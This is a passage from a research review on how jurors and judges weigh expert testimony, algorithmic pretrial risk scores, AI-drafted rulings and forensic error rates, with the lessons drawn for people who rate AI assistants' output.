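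Instead, the experiment found a scepticism effect. Jurors convicted more often whenever an opposing expert testified, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the opponent had addressed its methods. McAuliff and Duckworth note one faint sign of sensitivity in the same experiment. Jurors who read the methodological criticism rated the sound study somewhat higher than the one without a control group, but the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear in the verdicts.

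One explanation, suggested in Kovera's overview, is that jurors who heard two experts disagree doubted that the field accepted the research, and then doubted both experts. That inference seems reasonable for someone who cannot judge the argument, but it means a bad critic can make jurors doubt a good study.

More recent experiments show that an opposing expert can have a strong effect. Hans describes one by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) in which a defence expert said either that a crime-scene fingerprint was too poor to support a conclusion or that it ruled out the defendant. Both replies neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. Such testimony can protect a defendant from a mistaken match, but it would probably also neutralise a correct one, so the effect may reflect general scepticism rather than sensitivity to the quality of the evidence.

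In at least one experiment, by Jones and Kovera in 2015, an opposing expert made jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study. The expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and explain why each undermined the study's conclusion. The experts in Levett and Kovera's transcript could explain their criticism only in words. The benefit of a second opinion may therefore depend on how well the expert teaches, which also matters for proposals to have AI systems debate each other.

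### Cross-examination and deliberation

Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record. Kovera reports that well-informed questions helped jurors recognise when a study lacked a control group, but not when it failed to measure what it was supposed to.

In Chorn and Kovera's second experiment, 192 mock jurors considered the same kinds of intelligence testing as the judges had. In some versions, a lawyer asked the psychologist about the quality of the test. She said how reliable it was and, where it applied, conceded that her expectations could have biased the result. Jurors who heard this were no better at evaluating the evidence than those who didn't. The contrast in reliability was mild, since she called the weaker test "average" and the stronger one "excellent". But her admission about bias was explicit and should have been hard to miss.

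Salerno and colleagues had more success with 192 students, who formed 32 juries of six. The researchers used a version of the PCB trial in which two experts contradicted each other. One expert's study had a control group, gave rats realistic doses and had passed peer review, while the other's had none of these. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers alternated which side had the better study. All the jurors heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, fees and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

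Jurors rated each expert's credibility on a six-point scale before and after deliberating. Those who had heard about the flaws rated the experts almost equally before deliberation, at 4.52 for the stronger and 4.45 for the weaker, but afterward the ratings were 5.07 and 3.52. This sensitivity effect appeared only after deliberation. Those who had heard only about credentials and fees rated the weaker expert slightly higher at first, then favored the stronger one after deliberation by a much smaller margin, 4.76 to 4.36.

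The results for verdicts are less clear. On a 22-point scale that combined each juror's verdict with her confidence in it, average accuracy rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation in both conditions. The conditions differed only when the researchers took into account jurors' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Without the questions about the flawed study, jurors who disliked such thinking seemed to become less accurate during deliberation, although the evidence for that decline was borderline.

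The lawyers in this experiment may have succeeded because they pointed out flaws that people already half understand, such as a missing comparison group and unrealistically large doses. The lawyers in Chorn and Kovera's study had to teach jurors why a tester's expectations matter. If that is the reason, cross-examination works best when it reminds jurors of something they already half understand, and an assistant that flags an error will help a rater most when she could almost have found the error herself.

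Salerno and colleagues also coded what the juries said. Of 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% were about the content of their testimony and 14% were about surface features such as credentials and fees. Thirteen of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better study. Surprisingly, juries that spent a larger share of their discussion on surface features were more likely to agree on that verdict.

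The benefit appeared only when the lawyers had exposed the weaker study's flaws and the jurors who commented on surface features already favoured the stronger expert. The researchers think these jurors used the comments to win over fellow jurors who could not follow, or did not care about, the scientific argument. Other jurors rated them as more persuasive the more they talked about surface features, whereas jurors who favoured the weaker expert were rated as less persuasive the more they did so.

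The evidence for an overall link between surface talk and better verdicts is weak. The analysis covered only 32 juries, and the link was barely significant (p = 0.048), with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Surface talk is also a risky way to reach the right verdict. The experts' credentials and fees were similar by design, so comments about them were poor reasons to prefer either expert, and they helped only because the jurors who made them had already judged the research correctly.

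### Evidence that jurors do not simply defer

Neil Vidmar and Shari Seidman Diamond (2001) reviewed research on juries and experts and argued that jurors are not simply overawed by scientists. Arizona later gave them and their colleagues rare permission to record the jury deliberations in 50 civil trials.

Jurors in Arizona may submit questions to witnesses. Hans reports that the juries put 257 questions to experts. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, a third were about causation, and others asked how the expert had reached a conclusion. During deliberations, jurors discussed credentials but spent more effort on whether the experts were right, and the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence. Hans and her colleagues also found, in a mock trial about DNA evidence, that jurors with less formal education gained the most understanding from deliberation.

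An Australian experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers staged a live homicide trial for 12 mock juries, with cross-examination, opposing forensic experts, directions from a judge and group deliberation. The juries neither deferred to the experts nor ignored them, and they correctly saw that the scientific evidence did not settle the case.

These studies are strong evidence that jurors consider more than who is speaking, but weaker evidence that they evaluate the content well. A juror can ask a sensible question about causation, get a confident answer, and still not realise that the study behind it had a confound.

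Comparisons with judges have a similar weakness, since a judge who misses the same flaws as the jury will tend to agree with it. In a classic study from the 1960s, the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of trials, and later work found that disagreement was no more common in complex cases. This suggests that juries do not become much less reliable when the evidence is difficult, but the agreement could also come from shared mistakes.

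The mock-jury experiments have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Researchers know which evidence is flawed because they wrote it, but the trials are often short written summaries, the participants are often students, and the verdicts have no real consequences. Many experiments also leave out deliberation, which is when the jurors in Salerno and colleagues' study seem to have learned to tell the two experts apart. Some rely on one flaw in one study to change verdicts, though a juror may sensibly decide that it should not change hers when the rest of the case is strong.

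Case studies of real trials can sometimes show where a jury went wrong. Hans describes 13 complex trials examined by the legal scholar Richard Lempert, who judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one trial, several workers had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence had called no witness to explain this. The jurors understood the expert and followed his reasoning, but they could not have found the problem by examining his testimony more closely, because it did not mention this variation.

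## Do judges follow algorithmic recommendations, and why?

American courts provide some evidence of how people behave when their decisions have consequences, which mock trials cannot show. Many of these courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. These tools are far simpler than an AI assistant that writes explanations, but the judge is in much the same position as a rater, since she gets advice from a machine, may reject it, and often has only minutes to decide.

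### What a risk tool tells a judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. She may set money bail, a sum that the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. She mainly considers the risks that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that adds up weighted points for nine factors, mainly the defendant's age, past convictions and past failures to appear in court. It does not use race or gender. The judge sees a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with other considerations, such as the type of charge, to recommend an action.

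The scores are predictions, whereas the recommendation also depends on how much risk somebody has decided to accept. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) gives an example from Kentucky, where a checklist assigned each defendant between 0 and 24 points. In 2011 the state began recommending no money bail for anyone with fewer than 14 points, which covered 90% of cases. Before then, judges had spared only 32% of defendants from money bail. A cut-off of 4 would have matched their existing practice. A judge who rejected the new recommendation might therefore have agreed with the prediction behind it.

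### How often judges override, and how well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one. The recommendations still affected their decisions. At the score where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points.

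A judge might override the algorithm because she accepts more risk than its designers do, or because she thinks its prediction about a particular defendant is wrong. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to measure the judge's skill at predicting behaviour separately from her tolerance of risk.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them miss a court date or commit a new crime, a misconduct rate of 20%. If the algorithm had released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores, perhaps 144 would have committed misconduct, a rate of 18%. In that case, the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. If she had agreed with the algorithm about who was riskiest and only released more people than it advised, the two rates would be equal.

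The algorithm's 18% is hard to estimate because the 800 people it would release include some whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers compared misconduct among defendants released by stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone below that score. This method assumes that the pattern across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. Several other methods gave similar results.

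On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. These figures describe the judges as a group, because the estimates for individuals are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained an algorithm for each group to imitate its decisions using only the original algorithm's inputs. The more skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that the extra information helped them, while the less skilled judges did worse than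 theirs.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also reacted more strongly to irrelevant events. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points in the few work periods after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The skilled judges' rate hardly changed.

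The evidence suggests that most of these judges relied too little on the algorithm. They overrode predictions that were better than their own, much as the overconfident fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study did. But a supervisor could not tell the good judges from the bad ones by counting overrides.

The law in this city required judges to consider only the prevention of misconduct, and the results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes when each was examined separately. Some judges may have pursued other aims anyway, which could make them look unskilled by this measure, but their overrides would still have fallen short of the aim set by law.

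Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow the same kind of advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 RAND report, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release a defendant less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. This was partly because judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous job and district also helped predict how often they followed the advice, but about half the variation remained unexplained.

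The judges who followed the advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who followed the advice less could release more people without harming public safety. If so, their overrides do harm mainly by keeping people in jail unnecessarily.

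### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

None of these figures shows how much the advice changed judges' minds, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured this. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return, known as a signature bond, or require cash bail. The paper's counts give these rates of agreement.

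| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Without seeing the recommendation, the judge made the same decision as the tool in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

Although the judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, the rate of wrong decisions was about the same with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Seeing the recommendation does not seem to have made the judge better at telling when it was right.

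*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the early data from the trial, which Imai and colleagues first analysed, cover only one judge. The 1,891 cases therefore show only how that judge responded. Another judge might have responded quite differently, given the wide variation that Anwar and colleagues found.

The first cases were only about 40% of those in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full results and refers to the decision-makers as "Commissioners", in the plural. Again, the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the tool's output and 58% when they did not. But about the same share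 of defendants committed new crimes in the two groups (28% and 27%), and neither missed court dates nor days in jail differed significantly.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The tool may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not when they had to pay cash. If so, even perfect advice, perfectly followed, could have improved few outcomes. Bail's small effect might also explain why Anwar and colleagues found that more lenient judges saw no more reoffending.

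The Wisconsin results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm did better than nine judges in ten.

The two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a harsh cut-off could not count against the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as given, which were harsher than the judge's own decisions. The tools also differed, and the scores in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct well, almost matching a more sophisticated algorithm. Whether a judge defers too much or too little therefore depends on how well her tool predicts misconduct and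 where its designers set the cut-off, neither of which she is likely to know.

### Why a recommendation can work without persuading

Judges may follow an algorithm's recommendation because it provides useful information or because it protects them from blame. Albright tests these two explanations against each other.

She starts from the judge's incentives. If a judge lets a defendant go without money bail and he commits a crime, the public can see her mistake. If she sets bail he can't afford and he stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. In a slightly simplified form of Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

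p<sub>m</sub> · B > p<sub>d</sub> · K

p<sub>m</sub> is the chance that the defendant commits misconduct if the judge is lenient, B is the blame she would then face, p<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and K is the burden on her of detaining someone.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance of misconduct if she releases a defendant, and a 50% chance that money bail would keep him in jail. Blame for misconduct would be a loss of 10 units to her, and detaining him would be a loss of 3. Her expected loss is then 2 from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so she sets bail. If an official recommendation to be lenient lets her share the blame, her loss from blame might fall to 7. The expected loss from leniency then drops to 1.4, and she releases him without bail, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

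A 2011 change in Kentucky law offered a way to tell the two explanations apart. Before June 2011, a court officer telephoned the judge within a day of the arrest, described the case, and could mention whether the checklist put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk. The new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The state calculated the scores the same way before and after the change.

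If recommendations affect decisions only by conveying a prediction, the new recommendations should have changed nothing, because judges already had access to the risk levels. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not towards high-risk ones.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges became more lenient at every score below the cut-off, including scores that had always clearly indicated low risk.

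She then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Even before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Judges heard them described as "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The additional 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

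The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might have come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time. To check, Albright measured the label's effect at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label differed but the recommendation was the same. That effect was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%.

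Albright found a similar result in a simpler check of people charged with minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by improving predictions. They are weaker evidence that blame is the reason judges follow them, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have seen the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted and felt obliged to comply. They may also have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for refusing. Either motive would produce the same pattern in the data as blame would.

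People's accounts of their own decisions make the blame explanation more plausible. Albright cites a report that judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described the opposite pressure, toward caution: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". Going against such a warning exposes a person to more blame than making the same decision without one.

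Research on older kinds of advice shows that advice influences judges even when it is wrong. Albright describes work by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments based on a worksheet. Officials sometimes filled in the worksheet incorrectly, making the recommended sentence too high or too low, and these mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed. This is closer to over-reliance than anything in the Kentucky data, because the judges had the case in front of them and still moved towards the wrong number.

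If blame partly explains this influence, a person can defer to an assistant without trusting it, and evidence about its accuracy may not change her behaviour much. Her reliance would depend instead on whom others hold responsible when a decision goes wrong, which is one reason researchers have tried accountability as a remedy. People who rate AI output rarely face public criticism, so if they defer to a displayed verdict, they may do so for other reasons.

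### Using scores selectively

A recommendation's influence can also fade. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the same Kentucky law earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the number of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Her findings are compatible with Albright's, whose data end two years after the law took effect. A recommendation may protect judges less as it becomes routine, or judges may learn that overriding it has no consequences.

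Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found something similar in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. Their paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

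Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants, even though the algorithm gave them higher risk scores because young people are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less responsible for what they do, so this leniency is a mistake only if prediction is all that matters. Such overrides fit Green's point that risk scores leave out some of what a judge has to balance.

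Other forms of selective use are harder to defend. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges a hypothetical drug case in which the defendant was either poor or relatively well off. Adding the same risk information made the judges less likely to jail the better-off defendant and more likely to jail the poor one. In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found signs that the tool led the judge to be more lenient with women whatever their risk, and harsher with men it scored as risky, though this evidence is tentative because only about a fifth of the defendants were women. Still, these differences illustrate how the same score can reinforce a judge's different instincts about different people.

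The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed American judges who conduct pretrial hearings. They described using algorithmic scores to deal with minor cases quickly or to justify decisions that might be criticized, and disregarding scores that seemed too low for a serious accusation. A judge who cites a score only when it supports her decision will often appear to agree with the algorithm, even if it has had no effect on her decisions.

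Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this to the way courts were organised rather than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs about the reports in which judges would have seen the tool's output, and officials had weakened the tool in response to years of opposition. Judges also received little information about it, and many had no real opportunity to be persuaded by it.

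What judges say in interviews may not match what they do, and a judge is unlikely to admit that a machine made her decision. The Wisconsin trial compares actual decisions, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot show the judge's reasons. Together, the interviews and the trial suggest that judges neither follow the tools blindly nor evaluate them carefully. They tend to use a score when it is convenient, and the few who improve on the algorithm do so because they know which additional facts matter.

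### Drafts written by generative AI

A risk tool gives the judge a number and perhaps one line of advice. Generative AI can write the whole ruling, with reasons and citations, so the judge has much more to check. Some of it is easy to check, since anyone with a legal database can find out whether a cited case exists.

Courts have nonetheless issued rulings with errors of this kind. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious mistakes, including quotations that did not exist. Both later told the US Senate that their staff had used AI tools to help write the drafts and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether a judge who reads an AI draft carefully will notice its mistakes.

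A case in Georgia comes closer to rubber-stamping. In 2025 the state's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases, which the appeals judges suspected AI had invented. One side's lawyer had apparently prepared the order and the judge had signed it. American judges often sign orders that lawyers have drafted, and they did so before generative AI existed.

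Such incidents cannot show how common the problem is. They become public because a lawyer or a higher court notices an error, while undetected errors and correctly rejected drafts leave no public record. Surveys can estimate how many judges use these tools, but judges cannot report errors they missed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, the same facts that the risk tool used in the Wisconsin cases and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the risk tool, the model was harsher than the judge and would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. But the researchers did not show the model's answers to a judge.

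No published experiment appears to have tested which AI-written draft rulings serving judges approve when some are sound and others contain known errors. We therefore don't know whether judges would be as wary of a fluent draft as many of them are of a risk score.

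## Do jurors use information about forensic error rates?

Few judges know how accurate their risk tool is, so it seems natural to tell them. Of the signs of expertise on Goldman's list, a track record is also the easiest for a developer to supply for an AI assistant. The best evidence on how laypeople use information about accuracy comes from forensic science, where jurors must decide how much weight to give an expert's report that a defendant's DNA or fingerprint matches evidence from the crime scene.

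### How laboratory error limits a match

Suppose a laboratory reports that a defendant's DNA matches blood from a crime scene. If the blood isn't his, either he shares the relevant DNA profile by coincidence or the laboratory made a mistake, such as swapping two samples. Suppose the chance of a coincidental match, called the random match probability, is one in a million, and the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand tests.

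The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of a reported match if the blood is the defendant's, divided by the probability of a reported match if it isn't. Assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match, this is

1 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 999

Bayes's rule says how far this should move a juror:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely she thought it was that the blood was his before she heard about the DNA, and the posterior odds express how likely she should think it is afterwards. If her prior odds were 1 to 1,000, her posterior odds are about 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If she forgets about laboratory error, she multiplies her prior odds by a million instead of about 1,000 and becomes 99.9% sure.

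If the laboratory tested 1,001 men, one of whom left the blood, it would match the right man and, by mistake, about one of the other thousand. A man with a reported match is therefore only as likely as not to have left the blood.

| How often the laboratory wrongly reports a match | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 91,000 | 98.9% |
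| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 | 9% |

Even if better genetic testing cut the chance of a coincidental match to one in a trillion, the likelihood ratio would only rise from 999 to 1,000. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, therefore argues that jurors should think of the evidence as a report of a match rather than as a match. In tests of DNA laboratories between 1988 and 1994, he and his colleagues found false matches at rates between one in several hundred and one in several thousand. Laboratories may make fewer errors now, but their error rate still limits how strong the evidence from a reported match can be.

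Reiser (2015), in *The Impact of Narrative Consistency on Jurors' Utilization of DNA Evidence*, describes how a jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, largely because of a DNA match, although eleven alibi witnesses had placed him in another state. More than three years later, a new test showed that the match was a mistake.

### General error rates

The simplest way to inform jurors is for the expert to mention an error rate, but this often has no effect. In 1995, Koehler and two colleagues told mock jurors that the chance of a human error leading to an incorrect report was about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. Neither figure affected verdicts, according to *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022).

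Reiser found the same with 204 American adults who read about a theft from an office safe. All of them learned that the defendant's DNA matched DNA on the safe and that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 100 million. Some also learned that the laboratory wrongly declares a match in about 1 in 100 tests, which should cut the likelihood ratio from 100 million to 100. This information had no significant effect on their verdicts, their estimates of the defendant's guilt or their opinion of the DNA evidence. Perhaps those who weren't told the error rate already assumed that laboratories make mistakes, but we would also expect this result if people ignored the error rate.

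Information about error rates changed verdicts in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), by Garrett, Crozier and Grady. The 897 online participants read testimony that matched either fingerprints or, using a new technique, voices. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint evidence. Among participants who read that evidence, information about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds (an odds ratio of 0.32), which would reduce a conviction rate of 50% to 24%. It had no comparable effect on those who read the voice evidence, which they already distrusted.

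The researchers conclude that jurors adjust the weight they give forensic evidence according to what they already believe about its reliability. This makes sense, since someone who thinks fingerprinting is infallible has more to learn from an error rate than someone who already doubts it. But the experiment didn't compare a high error rate with a low one, so we can't tell whether the information made jurors more sensitive to the evidence's reliability or just more sceptical of it.

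Admitting that errors are possible, without saying how often they happen, seems to make people sceptical. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, gave 1,252 people, mostly from the United States and India, a short description of a robbery and asked how likely it was that the defendant was the robber, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.16 without a fingerprint and about 4.4 when an examiner reported a match. When the examiner reported a match but added that the print could have come from someone else, the average was only 3.50, which was not significantly different from the average without a fingerprint.

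This looks like an overreaction, because every examiner could truthfully admit the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a 2011 test in which fingerprint examiners judged 444 pairs of prints from the same finger and 444 pairs from different fingers. The examiners correctly declared 409 matches and wrongly declared three, so a reported match had a likelihood ratio of about 136. The participants treated evidence of roughly this kind as almost worthless once the examiner admitted that it might be wrong. By contrast, an examiner who put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power was no more persuasive than one who simply reported a match.

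Ribeiro and colleagues had more success by describing how examiners had performed on a test. Their 738 participants, nearly all in England, read about a murder and a fingerprint on the victim's windowsill. Some were told how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs of prints examiners had judged correctly. Depending on the version, the examiners' accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 99%. Others instead read a likelihood ratio, which ranged from 5 to several million.

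People who read the test results were more confident that the print was the defendant's, and that he was guilty, when the examiners were more accurate. The size of the likelihood ratio had a much weaker effect on whether people thought the print was his, and no significant effect on whether they thought he was guilty.

In a second experiment, 499 people estimated how likely it was that the print was the defendant's. Their average estimate was 65 out of 100 when examiners were 63% accurate and 89 when they were 99% accurate. The average estimates for guilt were 60 and 73. Adding a likelihood ratio of 5.5 million made little difference to either estimate. The participants were right to give it little weight. If examiners wrongly declare a match for 37 of 100 non-matching pairs and correctly declare one for 63 of 100 matching pairs, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of only 63/37, or about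 1.7, however rare the print's features are.

Participants in this study did respond to the error rate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that they found it easier to use because they knew where it came from. But the study's weak examiners were also wrong 37% of the time, whereas the highest error rate in Koehler's 1995 experiment was 2%, so people may notice error rates only when they are very high.

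### An examiner's own record

Forensic scientists have objected that an error rate for the whole field is little evidence about a particular laboratory or case. In 1996 the US National Research Council took this view, arguing that experts should not combine general error rates with the random match probability. Koehler replies that not every laboratory can be better than average, though there is always some reason to think a particular one is, such as an experienced analyst or a check by a colleague.

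A laboratory's own record would be preferable if it were long enough. But a laboratory that makes no mistakes in ten tests could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 26%, since a laboratory with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. After 100 tests without a mistake, the upper limit is 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it below 1 in 1,000. In a 1995 Virginia case, the judge refused to hear about other laboratories' mistakes in proficiency tests because there was no evidence that the Virginia laboratory had made any.

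Mock jurors respond to an individual examiner's record. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, told a nationally representative sample of Americans that a fingerprint examiner's performance on a proficiency test was high, medium, low or very low. Worse scores made them give the examiner's opinion less weight, which affected their judgements of guilt. People told nothing about the examiner's proficiency trusted the testimony about as much as those told it was high.

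But it made no difference whether the examiner's mistakes were false matches, missed matches or a mixture. It should have, because false matches weaken the evidence from a reported match much more than missed matches do. In the 2011 test, examiners missed 35 true matches and declared three false ones, so they were about 136 times as likely to report a match when there was one as when there wasn't. If they had instead missed three and falsely declared 35, the same number of mistakes, that figure would have been about 13. An AI assistant's overall accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. A rater who sees the assistant flag a sentence as false needs to know how often it flags true sentences, while one who sees it approve a sentence needs to know how often it misses false ones.

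In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) tested whether verdicts depend on an examiner's results on blind proficiency tests, which examiners take without knowing that they are being tested. In the first of two experiments, 1,398 people read a trial in which the main evidence was a fingerprint or a bite mark. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes on blind tests in the past year, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without offering proof, or didn't mention her proficiency. Fewer people convicted when she had made six mistakes than when she didn't mention her proficiency. A perfect record did not increase convictions, presumably because people already assumed that examiners were good.

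Even so, 65% convicted after hearing testimony from the examiner with six mistakes, as did 71% of the 1,420 participants in the second experiment. Whether this is too many depends on how many tests the examiner took, since six mistakes would be alarming in 20 tests but not in 2,000. In the second experiment, a perfect record did raise convictions. It also helped the examiner withstand cross-examination, which reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record. By contrast, *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that cross-examination about the weaknesses of fingerprint evidence had no effect. Cross-examination may work better when the lawyer can ask about a bad test result.

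These are sensitivity effects, although most of the change came from people judging bad examiners more harshly. In both of Crozier and colleagues' experiments, the information changed people's opinions of the examiner but not of fingerprint or bite-mark comparison in general.

Realistic trials may weaken such effects. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness?* (2016), by Koehler, Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues, compared an online experiment with a realistic jury simulation that used actual jurors or people eligible to serve. Online, people gave forensic evidence somewhat more weight if scientists had tested the method, but this effect disappeared in the simulation. The examiner's background and experience mattered in both. Most experiments on error rates used short written cases, in which a number is easy to notice, so they may exaggerate how much a track record would matter in court,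 or to a rater in her hundredth hour with the same assistant.

### Do jurors undervalue forensic matches?

Many experiments have found that jurors trust forensic evidence too little, rather than too much. Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, studied members of an Illinois jury pool and found that they tended to give a match less weight than it deserved. Better explanations of the random match probability reduced this undervaluing without leading people to overvalue the evidence. Surprisingly, when information about fairly high laboratory error rates had any noticeable effect, it made people more willing to convict.

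One possible reason is that these jurors had expected an even higher error rate. Learning the error rate might reassure someone who distrusts a laboratory and alarm someone who thinks it never makes mistakes. This explanation is a guess, but it would also fit the fall in convictions on fingerprint evidence.

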